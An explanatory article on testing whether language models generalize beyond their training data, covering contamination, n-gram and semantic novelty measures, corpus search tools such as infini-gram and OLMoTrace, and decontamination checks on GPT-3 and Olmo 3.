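# Using Training Data to Test Whether Language Models Go Beyond What They Were Trained On

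## What it means for an ability to go beyond the training data

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a very large collection of existing text. Such models now answer exam questions, write software and contribute to mathematical proofs. When a model answers a question correctly, it may have worked out the answer, or its training text may have contained the question and its solution, in the same or different words. To tell these cases apart, researchers compare what the model can do with the text it was trained on.

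Comparative psychologists, who test the mental abilities of animals, have long faced a similar problem. Before crediting an animal with a skill, they consider its previous training and its familiarity with the experimental setup, and they try to rule out other ways of solving the task. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), which describes a set of such tests for artificial agents, recommends these methods for AI research too. A language model's training corpus, which is all the text used in every stage of its training, is the counterpart of an animal's history.

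### How a language model learns

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers split text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. A web page with an exam question and its answer goes through the same procedure as any other text.

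*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. "Midtraining" then used another 100 billion tokens, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and a further 50 or 100 billion tokens accustomed the model to long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the pretraining text of the smaller Olmo model at 23.7 terabytes. Other developers use far more text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model, was pretrained on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026).

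Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and solve tasks. Olmo 3's developers first trained it on example responses to imitate, then on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally with reinforcement learning. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes this last step as two linked jobs, with a generator that runs the model to produce attempts at a problem and a trainer that updates the parameters according to how well the attempts did. In mathematics or programming, a computer can often grade the attempts. Researchers disagree about whether this training adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

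The training stages overlap. The Olmo team deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into midtraining, so even the "base" model had already learned from examples of post-training tasks. Much of the later material was also synthetic. The team used about 4.9 million hours of processor time to generate text and filter problems, and discarded problems that the model already solved too often to learn from.

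Synthetic text and the model's own practice attempts count as training data because they change the parameters just as web pages do. A model might learn a technique by trying ten thousand problems against an automatic checker. That technique may go beyond everything people have written down, but the model may have used it thousands of times before the test. A search of only the pretraining text would miss those uses and could make the technique look new to the model.

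### Why a separate test set is not enough

To avoid mistaking memory for ability, machine learning researchers usually train a model on one part of their data and test it on another. Benchmark research relies on this separation, as *FictionalQA* (2025) notes. It is easy to maintain when one team assembles a modest dataset and splits it, but it fails when the training set is trillions of tokens of web text that nobody has read, because people post test questions online, discuss them, translate them and publish solutions. The presence of test questions or their equivalents in the training data is called contamination, and even a small amount can inflate a score. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that scores on a mathematics test rose with the number of copies of the test in the pretraining text.

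Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, a critique of common claims about language models, argue that writing new questions is not enough to ensure that a test differs from the training data. Researchers could check for little more than exact matches between the two, so a "new" question might closely resemble one in the corpus without anyone noticing. Rogers and Luccioni cite a finding that even in much smaller datasets, those of three popular question-answering benchmarks, about 30% of the test items had near-duplicates in the training data. Searching the public web can't rule out overlap either, since a company may train on text that never appeared there. Thousands of researchers had typed their hardest test cases into OpenAI's interface, and until spring 2023 the company did not exclude such data from training by default.

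One of their examples is a 2023 study that tested GPT-4 on newly written cases, checked those cases against public web data, and concluded that the model had a very advanced theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe. At least two later studies reached the opposite conclusion. The disagreement does not prove that the training data contained similar cases, but it does show that using new test cases did not guarantee a reliable conclusion.

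### Emergent properties

Much of the debate about abilities beyond the training data has used the term "emergent properties". Rogers and Luccioni found that researchers use it in several incompatible ways, most of them unrelated to novelty.

An ability is often called emergent if large models have it and small ones lack it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with six billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Some writers also require the jump to be sharp and hard to predict. Part of that sharpness can come from the scoring. An article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI points out that exact-match scoring treats an answer with one wrong digit the same as a wildly wrong one. Suppose a model gets each digit of a four-digit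 answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁴, so a steady rise in *p* from 0.5 to 0.95 raises the score from 6% to 81%.

Rogers and Luccioni argue that, whatever the shape of the curve, comparing models of different sizes cannot show that an ability came from anything other than training data similar to the test. If both the small and the large model trained on such data, the large one should do better anyway, because it has more capacity to learn it.

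Other authors call a property emergent if the model acquired it during pretraining, though Rogers and Luccioni suggest the word "learned" would suffice. Complexity scientists use the term differently. Krakauer and colleagues say emergence requires a new, simpler description of a system that still predicts its behaviour, as fluid dynamics describes water without tracking each molecule. A model might form such a compact internal representation of a task even if its training data contained many examples of it.

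The remaining usage, which is closest to the question of novelty, refers to a property that the model has although nobody explicitly trained it for that property. Rogers and Luccioni distinguish a loose and a strict reading of this. On the loose reading, the developers did not know that the data contained relevant examples. ChatGPT's plausible but often illegal chess moves would then qualify, even though the web holds vast numbers of chess transcripts, and developers would only be learning what was already online. On the strict reading, the model had no exposure to training data for the property.

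Establishing an emergent property in this strict sense requires evidence about the training corpus, because exposure to relevant training data would also produce high scores. Researchers cannot check the corpus of a commercial model whose training data is secret. They could in principle check an open corpus, but Rogers and Luccioni found no detailed studies relating a particular output to the amount and kind of evidence in the text, and no method for doing so. They concluded that there was no evidence for emergent properties in the strict sense, and that learning from data remained the better explanation of high performance. They cited findings that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did better on older benchmarks than on newly released ones.

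That verdict dates from 2024. In lecture slides from September 2025, Rogers (2025) still held that nobody could show such a property without analysing the pretraining data, and that no method went beyond obvious memorization. Other work may since have supplied the missing evidence. The 2024 argument is strongest as an account of what would count as proof. It is weaker as a case for the rival view, because better scores on old tests show that exposure helps but not that it explains everything.

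The strict sense is also hard to apply because "training data for that property" can mean several things. Rogers gives the example of a model that can translate from French. This ability might count as emergent if the corpus held no word lists, no translated word lists, no parallel texts (the same passage in both languages), or no French at all. Success without parallel texts would already be interesting, but success without any French would hardly be possible. A claim of novelty therefore means little until its author says which data were absent. In Rogers's survey of 220 researchers and doctoral students in language processing, most did not believe in emergence, but most also took the word to mean roughly "generalization", which does not require the data to lack all relevant evidence.

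### Six explanations of one correct answer

The French example suggests that going beyond the training data is a matter of degree. The six explanations below are ordered from closest to the training text to farthest from it. This order is provisional and doesn't come from a published source.

Suppose a model correctly solves this school problem: "A printer packs 263 boxes with 4,817 leaflets each, and 1,000 leaflets turn out to be spoiled. How many good leaflets are there?" The answer is 263 × 4,817 − 1,000 = 1,265,871.

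1. *Verbatim recall.* The corpus contains the problem word for word with its answer, and the model reproduces what followed. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) applies a strict test for this kind of memory: give the model the beginning of a training example and see whether it continues with the exact remainder.
2. *Recall of a paraphrase.* The corpus has 263 crates of 4,817 bolts, of which 1,000 are rusty, or the leaflet problem in Spanish. A search for the English sentence finds nothing, but the number 1,265,871 is there to remember.
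3. *Familiarity with the type of test.* The corpus has thousands of school problems, none with these numbers. From them the model has learned that "each" usually calls for multiplication and "spoiled" for subtraction. In a multiple-choice test a shortcut might do the rest: 3 × 7 ends in 1, so the answer does too, and perhaps only one option fits.
4. *A learned procedure applied to new values.* The corpus works through problems that multiply and then subtract, with other numbers. The model carries out the same steps on 263, 4,817 and 1,000.
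5. *A new combination of learned parts.* Some documents teach long multiplication and others teach subtraction, but none uses the two together. The model joins them.
6. *No precedent found.* A search for the problem, its paraphrases, its type, the procedure and the parts comes back empty. For this problem that would be astonishing, given how much arithmetic the web contains, and the search itself would be the first thing to doubt.

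More than one explanation can hold at once. A model might recognise the type of problem from practice, recall from a table that 263 × 4,817 is 1,266,871, and do only the subtraction afresh. Familiarity is also easy to underrate, because a model can be familiar with a type of problem even if no test item leaked into its training data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* reports that one open model's post-training data includes synthetic questions derived from the training portion of GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. A good score on the GSM8K test questions would then partly reflect practice on very similar questions.

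A direct way to separate recall from generalization is to compare models trained with and without a given item. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) explains this measure, called counterfactual memorization. A model that does well on an item only when it was in the training corpus has memorized it, while a model that does well either way has generalized. To test the leaflet problem this way, we would remove it from the corpus, retrain the model and ask again. A correct answer would rule out recall of that one document, though the bolts and the Spanish version might still be in the corpus. Retraining a large model for every item is also too expensive to be routine.

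Which explanations are plausible also depends on the kind of question. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) draws on a distinction between arbitrary and systematic facts. No rule determines that *The Shining* came out in 1977, so a model has to get the date from its data. But a model can work out that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 without having seen that comparison. The leaflet problem is systematic, and all six explanations are at least conceivable for it. When a model correctly states an arbitrary fact that seems to be missing from its corpus, the most likely explanations are that the model guessed or that the search missed the fact.

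### Whether "beyond" means anything

Some writers reject the question because they think everything a model does comes from its data, so nothing it does can go beyond that data. The blog post *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (jbetker, 2023) states this premise. After watching many training runs, jbetker reported that models with different designs converged on the same behaviour when trained long enough on the same dataset, and concluded that the dataset alone determines behaviour.

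Even if that is right, the conclusion about "beyond" does not follow, because data can cause an output without containing it. A pupil who learned all their arithmetic from one textbook can still solve a problem that isn't in it. If anything, the post strengthens the case for studying the corpus, since differences between models would originate there.

*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) goes further and treats a model as a statistical interpolator that cannot extrapolate past its training data. The paper assumes this without showing it, and the assumption is hard to reconcile with recent mathematics. Uzunoglu and colleagues note that in 2026 advanced models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, and to a construction in which the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow break down in finite time. These results could be called interpolation on the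 grounds that they recombine known techniques, but if interpolation includes solving famous open problems, calling a model an interpolator implies little about its limits.

Uzunoglu and colleagues make this more precise by defining a discovery as a true statement that is absent from the training data, with paraphrases counting as one statement. They start from an earlier theory of why models produce falsehoods, which assumes that false statements vastly outnumber true ones and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Under those assumptions, discovery is practically impossible for any learning method, because nothing in the data indicates which unseen statements are true. Science has more structure than the theory assumes, since known materials, for instance, make some untested formulas more plausible than others.

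The paper therefore adds a "frontier" of unseen statements, each with a probability of truth between two limits, α and β. It shows that a model will produce, on average, between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β) discoveries (true frontier statements) for every false one. If each candidate has an even chance of being true, that is one discovery per falsehood, so someone who saw only the discoveries would overestimate how reliable the model is.

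They also trained models on materials science and gene regulation, varying the share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training set. Models trained with a higher share gave more correct answers to test items from after their knowledge cutoffs, the latest dates from which their corpora are meant to include text. The training data influenced how many discoveries a model made without containing those discoveries. They counted exact matches with the target answers, so the corpus may still have contained close variants of a "discovery".

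An output is novel if nothing in a stated body of text matches it under a stated measure of similarity, so changing the measure can change the verdict. Researchers can look for shared n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens) or for passages with a similar meaning. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) takes the second approach and calls its measures "relative and distributional indicators". In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), researchers checked that 15-word runs sampled from their test passages never occurred in the pretraining corpora. Expert writers still judged some expressions with low n-gram novelty to be creative. The leaflet problem is new if we compare exact sentences, but not if we compare the arithmetic, which is thoroughly familiar.

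### What outsiders can establish about a model

Whether an ability is novel depends on the training corpus, so the claims researchers can defend depend on what the developer has released. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, mainly compare two levels of access. With a closed model, users send text to a hidden system and get text back. With an open-weight model, the developer has published the parameters and the code to use them, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. A few developers also publish the training corpus, as they do for open-data models such as Pythia, SmolLM and Olmo. Ettinger and colleagues released the data for every stage of Olmo 3. By contrast, *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* could give neither the training data nor the number of parameters for GPT-5-mini.

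A closed model is enough to show that some system can do a task at all. It is also enough for a single result that others can verify, such as a mathematical proof, because they can check the result without knowing what produced it.

Providers change closed models, sometimes without notice, and withdraw old ones, which makes it hard to support claims about how a model will behave next time. Michaelov and colleagues call this the versioning problem. On one test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Researchers can no longer repeat that comparison because both GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available.

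A second difficulty is that a correct answer may not come from the language model alone. A product such as ChatGPT may combine one or more language models with web search, a calculator, hidden instructions, filters and stored information about the user. If the product solves the leaflet problem, a calculator may have done the multiplication, or a search may have found the answer on a page published after training ended. In the second case, even a perfect search of the training corpus would find nothing, so the answer would look novel although the system had looked it up. Researchers can rule out these explanations by running an open-weight model on its own.

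Open weights do not reveal what a model learned from. Michaelov and colleagues consider them sufficient for evaluating and comparing models, but warn that unknown overlap between training and test data can seriously distort results. They add that research on the role of training data often needs the data itself, intermediate versions of the model, or both. For the question of novelty, the warning matters more than their general approval of open weights. The first three rows below follow their analysis, and the last two extend it to claims about the corpus.

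| Claim | Closed model | Open-weight model | Open-data model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system produced this correct answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model answers such questions at a stable rate | Only if the provider keeps the version fixed | Yes | Yes |
| The language model, not another part of the product, deserves the credit | No | Yes | Yes |
| The corpus lacks this answer under a stated measure | No | No | Yes, as far as the search reaches |
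| The model succeeds because of particular training examples | No | Rarely | Sometimes, with experiments on the data |

Supporting the last claim takes further work even when the data is complete. Finding a document that resembles an answer does not show that the model used it, and failing to find one may only mean that the search used the wrong words. The models that outsiders can examine most fully are also seldom the strongest. Ettinger and colleagues described their best model as the strongest fully open reasoning model of its time, but noted that it trailed the best open-weight models of similar size.

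## Searching the training data for the model's own output

The most direct way to compare a model with its corpus is to search the training data for text the model has written. If the model copied a coherent paragraph, the credit for its coherence belongs to the original writer. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues therefore argued in *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (2023) that generated text is clear evidence of a linguistic ability only if it is well-formed in the relevant respect and absent from the training data.

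### RAVEN, an early study of copying

They applied their 2021 method, RAVEN, to three small models with different designs, all trained on the same 103 million words of Wikipedia, and to GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on 7.7 billion words of web pages. Each model was given the openings of 1,000 documents outside its training set and wrote about 1,000 words after each one. The documents' original continuations served as a human baseline, which was needed because people also repeat titles and stock phrases.

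For each length *n*, the researchers measured the share of *n*-word runs (n-grams) that had appeared neither in the training set nor earlier in the same document. Longer runs are more often new, since a corpus may contain "will not be" but not "rules will not be". In the text from the Wikipedia models, 2–3% of two-word runs were new, compared with 6% in the human text. For three-word runs, the figures were 17–22% and 31%. Beyond six words, the models' text had a larger share of new runs than the human text, and fewer than 5% of its ten-word runs were copies.

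Sentence structure showed the same pattern. Between 83% and 87% of the sentences from the Wikipedia models had a grammatical structure that no training sentence had, compared with 82% of the human sentences. But only 7–8% of the links between words (such as a particular noun as the subject of a particular verb) were new, compared with 13% in human text. The models mostly built new sentences from familiar word pairs, which is the fifth of the six explanations for the leaflet problem, a new combination of learned parts.

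Some copies were very long, despite these averages. In several cases, GPT-2's entire continuation of an opening, more than 1,000 words, was in its training set. McCoy and colleagues suspected that repetition in the training data caused such copying. For example, the Wikipedia corpus has 159 formulaic articles about The Boat Race, a rowing competition, and all three Wikipedia models produced the same 100-word run, which occurs 56 times in that corpus. Copied runs of 100 words or more appeared in the training data over ten times on average, while a randomly chosen 100-word run typically appears once. A low overall rate of copying is therefore weak evidence about whether a particular passage is a copy.

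Searching the training data is more reliable than guessing what it contains. Researchers who study how children learn language have treated forms like "becomed" and "teached" as evidence that a child has learned a rule, because they assumed the child had never heard them. The same assumption would be false for GPT-2, whose training set contains the wrong regular form of all 92 basic irregular English verbs.

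### Searching trillions of tokens

Current corpora are hundreds of times larger than GPT-2's, so reading through one for every query would take far too long. Counting all the n-grams in advance doesn't work either, because a table of every five-token run in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would fill 28 terabytes, and longer runs would need much more. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) instead used a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there.

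Suppose the whole corpus is the string "aabaca". It has six starting positions, which sort as follows:

| Rank | Text from this position to the end | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 6 |
| 2 | aabaca | 1 |
| 3 | abaca | 2 |
| 4 | aca | 4 |
| 5 | baca | 3 |
| 6 | ca | 5 |

All occurrences of a string are now next to each other in the list. To count "a", the program finds the first and last entries that begin with it. These are at ranks 1 and 4, so there are four occurrences. The program finds each entry by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that can't contain the entry, and repeating. Doubling the corpus adds one step to this search, so a corpus of a trillion tokens needs about 40 steps.

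The same list also gives the longest match, which is the longest ending of the model's text that appears in the corpus. If a model has written "cab", the program finds no entry that begins with "cab", so it backs off by dropping the first letter and finds "ab" at rank 3. The longest match is therefore two letters long. In the corpus, "ab" is followed by "a", so a program that predicts text only by looking up such matches would continue with "a".

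Liu and colleagues indexed corpora totalling 5 trillion tokens in this way. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, counting how often a run of tokens appears took less than 20 milliseconds on average, whatever the length of the run. The index needs seven bytes per token, several times the size of the original text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a compressed index that takes up only 44% of the size of the text, and covered 46 terabytes in 50 days on a single machine. Searches were slower, taking up to 25 seconds for a string of 1,000 characters.

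Large-scale search also shows that short matches are so common that a six-token match is no sign of copying. Liu and colleagues compared human-written documents with a corpus of 360 billion tokens, after removing training documents that overlapped heavily with the human-written ones. Half of all tokens in the human-written documents still came after a run of at least six tokens that was in the corpus.

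Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, used another kind of index to repeat RAVEN's comparison on a larger scale. They compared output from the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, with the 334 billion tokens of the Pile. Their results reversed RAVEN's pattern. They found that 8% of the largest model's two-token runs were new, compared with 5% in human text, but 93% of its ten-token runs were new, compared with 98% in human text.

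They suggest the larger models and corpus may explain the difference. The methods also differed in two ways that could matter. RAVEN's main results come from models that could choose only among the 40 most likely next words. When McCoy and colleagues removed that limit, their models' short runs of words were also more often new than those in human text, though the models' writing was worse.

The human baselines differed too. Merrill and colleagues found that 13.6% of the Pile's held-out documents shared a run of 100 tokens with the training set, so they switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile's collection date. The model would have looked more original than people for runs of every length if they had used the held-out documents. RAVEN's baseline also came from held-out documents, and any similar overlap there would have made its models look more original by comparison.

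Generation settings had a large effect even for the same model. When Pythia always chose the most likely next token, only 69% of its ten-token runs were new. When it used a search procedure that keeps eight candidate continuations and returns the most probable, it produced a document containing 408 consecutive tokens from the training data. A novelty figure therefore applies to a model together with its settings. Larger models also copied more, with the average longest match rising from 4.2 tokens in the smallest Pythia model to 6.2 in the largest. Much of the copied text was boilerplate, such as a software licence that occurs 45,000 times in the Pile. The models were generally more confident in predicting training n-grams that had occurred more often.

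### Tracing an answer to documents

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, turned this kind of search into a public tool for the Allen Institute's Olmo models. A user asks a question, presses a button and sees which parts of the answer occur word for word in the training data. For the largest Olmo 2 model the tool searches every stage of training, 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens in all. It takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens and works in five steps:

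1. It finds every run of tokens in the answer that occurs verbatim in the data, stays within one sentence and isn't part of a longer matching run.
2. It keeps the most distinctive runs. For each run it multiplies together the frequencies of the individual tokens, which gives a low number if the run is long or its words are rare. The number of runs it keeps is 5% of the answer's length, or 23 for an average answer.
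3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run.
4. It merges overlapping runs, and merges excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by the words they share with the question and answer, giving more weight to unusual words.

In one demonstration, Olmo correctly solved a counting problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. In the post-training data, the tool found one step of the solution, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. Liu (2025), in *Going beyond open data*, comments that the model "could have easily learned it through memorization". That is plausible for the calculation, but the model also had to recognize that the problem required it, and the match gives no evidence of how the model did that.

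Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the answer or as evidence that it is true. The model might have learned the same phrase from thousands of other documents, or composed it itself. The Allen Institute (2025) was less cautious when it announced Olmo 3. It told users of the tool that they could see "not only what the model is doing, but why", a claim that exact matches can't support.

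The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, tried the tool by asking Olmo 3 for a short biography of himself. The biography wrongly described him as a co-founder of one AI company and an employee of another. The tool highlighted documents containing phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", but none of the documents were about Willison. This may be an unusually bad case, but irrelevant matches are common. In the developers' own evaluation, GPT-4o judged 63% of the top-ranked documents relevant to the conversation.

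The tool is more useful for suggesting explanations to test. One Olmo 2 model gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2023, although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. A search found post-training examples that gave the August date, and the team removed such statements from the data for its next model. If a model trained without them did not give the false date, that would be much better evidence that the examples caused the error than the match alone.

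### Why a paraphrase looks new

Exact matching can miss copied text when a few words have been changed. Suppose a model copies a long passage but replaces every eighth word. Every run of eight words includes a replacement, so a search for eight-word runs finds no matches and the passage looks entirely original, although seven-eighths of its words are copied. For shorter runs of *n* words, the share that still matches is (8 − *n*)/8, which is half for four-word runs and one in eight for seven-word runs. This also casts doubt on the six-word threshold in RAVEN and the ten-token figures for Pythia, because neither study could distinguish a new sentence from a reworded old one.

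Programmers make this kind of change whenever they rename variables. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could find the source of code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed word. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it fell far behind a rival method because each new name cut the match into short pieces that many other programs also contain.

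An exact search can miss the origins of a text even when a model reproduces it perfectly. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that models can complete a text word for word when their training data contains none of the text's n-grams of a chosen length. Presumably they learn such texts from shorter fragments or altered copies.

### Measuring similarity of meaning

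A search can compare meanings instead of words using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures their similarity and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* defines the novelty of an output as 1 minus its cosine similarity to the closest passage in the corpus. By this definition, a close paraphrase of a training passage should score near zero.

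The researchers applied this idea to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two small open-data model families. They first divided the pretraining data into passages of 512 tokens and retrieved the 100 closest to each output. A slower, more precise program then compared pieces of the output, 50 to 500 tokens long, with those passages. Finally, they divided each resulting score by the median score of comparable human text.

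The last stage is needed because even human text from outside the corpus gets a substantial similarity score, and that score varies with the text's length and subject. After the division, a score of 1 means the output is about as close to the corpus as fresh human writing, and a higher score means it is less novel. Preparing the corpora took about 8,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor, most of it to calculate the embeddings.

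When the models continued a human document, SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 slightly higher. When they wrote without a document to continue, they stayed closer to their training data, especially in short pieces. The researchers also tested three tasks, counting only answers that passed a check for correctness or quality. Answers to GSM8K's school word problems were relatively close to the training data, as expected when there are few ways to set out a correct solution. Rewritten texts and answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, were more novel. The larger SmolLM2 models were less novel than the smaller ones, as in Pythia.

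The most surprising result is that instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, made outputs more novel. The researchers take this as a sign that tuned models compose answers in new ways. In at least some cases, a simpler explanation is that the search included only the pretraining data. When asked how many people were in its family, the tuned SmolLM2 replied that as an AI it had no personal experiences. This reply scored 0.52, which counts as very novel. The researchers acknowledge that post-training explicitly teaches such replies, so this one might not be novel at all if it were compared with the whole training corpus.

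Individual scores should also be interpreted with caution. On a GSM8K question about two cars, the tuned and untuned versions of SmolLM2 did the same two divisions in nearly the same words, but scored 0.73 and 1.31 respectively. On a question about swallowing chewing gum, the untuned model answered that it is not harmful and scored 4.88, while the tuned model warned that gum can block the digestive system and scored 0.51. Both answers were counted as correct, but the tuned model's answer, which the scores rate as more novel, is also more doubtful because the reference answer is that the gum passes through.

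The researchers present the scores as a way to compare groups of outputs, and their broad findings held up better than these examples might suggest. When they used a different set of human answers as the baseline, the tuned models still scored as more novel than the untuned ones, though the two tuned models switched order. In a blind comparison of 149 pairs of answers, one human judge's choice of the more novel or creative answer matched the scores 83% of the time.

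Embeddings can also miss matches. They might place the problem about crates of bolts some distance from the one about boxes of leaflets because the subjects differ, even though a model trained on either would be able to answer both. Searches for semantic duplicates of test questions have the same weakness.

### Rare strings and good writing

Nonsense scores as highly novel on both n-gram counts and embeddings, because a model that strings words together at random will produce text that no corpus contains. McCoy and colleagues ran into this problem when they varied how their models chose words. Every change that made the text more novel also made it worse, at least by an automatic estimate of quality.

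In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, 26 professional writers read 50 passages of fiction from the *New Yorker* and 50 that two Olmo models had written from summaries of those stories. They judged whether short expressions in each passage made sense on their own, fitted their context, and were original. An expression counted as creative if a writer said yes to all three. The study and a small follow-up on newer models gathered 8,618 ratings in total.

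The researchers then used infini-gram to measure each expression's n-gram novelty. For each token, they found the longest run of tokens immediately before it that appeared in the corpus, and checked how often that token followed the run there. Expressions with many unusual continuations scored as highly novel.

An increase of one standard deviation in this score nearly doubled the odds that a writer would call an expression creative. Yet about 91% of the ratings for the most novel quarter of expressions were not "creative", partly because the writers found only about 7% of all expressions original. The measure also missed good writing made of ordinary words. About a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty, including a human author's line "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers."

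The most useful result for judging ability is that expressions with rarer wording fitted their context less well than others in the Olmo models' stories, but not in the human ones. With each standard deviation of added novelty, the odds that an expression suited its context fell by about 16% for the older model and 38% for the newer one. Rare wording was therefore more often a sign of error in these models' stories than in people's.

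The follow-up covered GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, with five passages from each. The odds that a writer would find an expression creative were about half as high for these models as for the human authors. As with the Olmo models, more novel expressions tended to fit their context less well, but the sample was too small to establish this link. The researchers also had no access to either model's training data. A writer judged that one of GPT-5's most novel expressions, which described blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", did not fit its context.

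The quality of fiction is partly a matter of taste, but the same problem arises with plain facts. GPT-2 often invented words that were absent from its training data, and 96% of them were correctly formed. But about 7% had meanings that clearly didn't suit the context, compared with 0.1% of the new words in human text. GPT-2 also described a device as weighing 1,240 pounds, or 735 kilograms. The correct figure is about 562 kilograms, so even if that string of words and numbers is rare, it isn't evidence that the model can convert pounds to kilograms.

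## Searching the training data for the test questions

Researchers can also start with a test instead of the model's output, and search the training data for each question or something equivalent. Developers do the same before training so they can delete the matches, which is called decontamination.

### The checks on GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), describes an early check of this kind on a web-scale corpus. The team had tried to delete all overlaps between its tests and the training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. To estimate the effect of these overlaps, they flagged every test item that shared a 13-gram with the pretraining data, then compared GPT-3's score on the remaining "clean" items with its score on the whole test.

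The check flagged more than half of the items in a quarter of the tests, but most scores hardly changed when the team left out the flagged items. Many of the matches did not include the answers. In three reading tests, the check flagged over 90% of the items because their passages were in the corpus, but in every case the team examined more closely, the questions and answers were not. The team did find 132 puzzles from the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to, although the corpus had them in a different format.

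Clean and flagged items may differ in difficulty, which weakens this comparison. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the clean items than on the whole test. A model 25 times smaller, which could memorize much less, showed a similar drop, so the flagged items may have been easier. If the clean items were easier instead, that could hide the effect of memorization.

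The team also searched the corpus for the arithmetic problems used in its tests, which included 2,000 three-digit additions and 2,000 three-digit subtractions. It looked for each problem written with either symbols or a word such as "plus", and found 17 of the additions and 2 of the subtractions. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, got 80% of the additions right and did even better at subtraction. Even if it had memorized all 17 additions, they would account for about 1% of the roughly 1,600 it got right. Many of its mistakes also looked like failed calculations, such as failing to carry a 1.

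This is good evidence against verbatim recall of sums in the two formats the team searched for. But the corpus might have contained the same sums in columns, tables or with the numbers swapped, and it presumably contained many other sums that a model could learn to add from. The search therefore makes the first explanation in the leaflet problem unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the model remembered the sums in another format or learned a procedure for adding.

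### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data

A 13-gram check misses reworded questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for semantic duplicates, which are training items that are worded differently from a test question but teach what is needed to solve it.

One of their examples comes from MBPP, a collection of short Python programming problems. The test problem says "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure", so [1, [2, 3]] should become [1, 2, 3]. Olmo 3's midtraining data includes a function that, according to its documentation, takes a list that may contain other lists and returns all the elements in one flat list. The test's reference solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists and processes them until none are left, while the training function goes through the elements in order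 and calls itself whenever it reaches an inner list. The two programs share little wording or code, but a model that has learned the training function can solve the test problem.

The search for such pairs had four steps:

1. The researchers computed embeddings for a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining text, and for all the data used to post-train its Instruct version.
2. For each test question, they ranked the training items by cosine similarity. From the closest 0.1% in each of five datasets, they took either the nearest 100 items or a random 100.
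3. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged each pair. It accepted a pair if the training item posed the same task, posed a harder task that included it, or supplied the insight needed to solve it. A stronger model then checked the accepted pairs.
4. The researchers labelled 190 pairs themselves to test the first judge. It accepted at least 96% of the pairs that they considered the same task. Where the training item posed a more general problem, it missed 30% of the pairs for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and 17% of those for MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates.

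The judge was necessary because embedding similarity is a rough guide to whether two texts are duplicates. Even among pairs with a similarity above 0.8, only 60% to 85% were duplicates.

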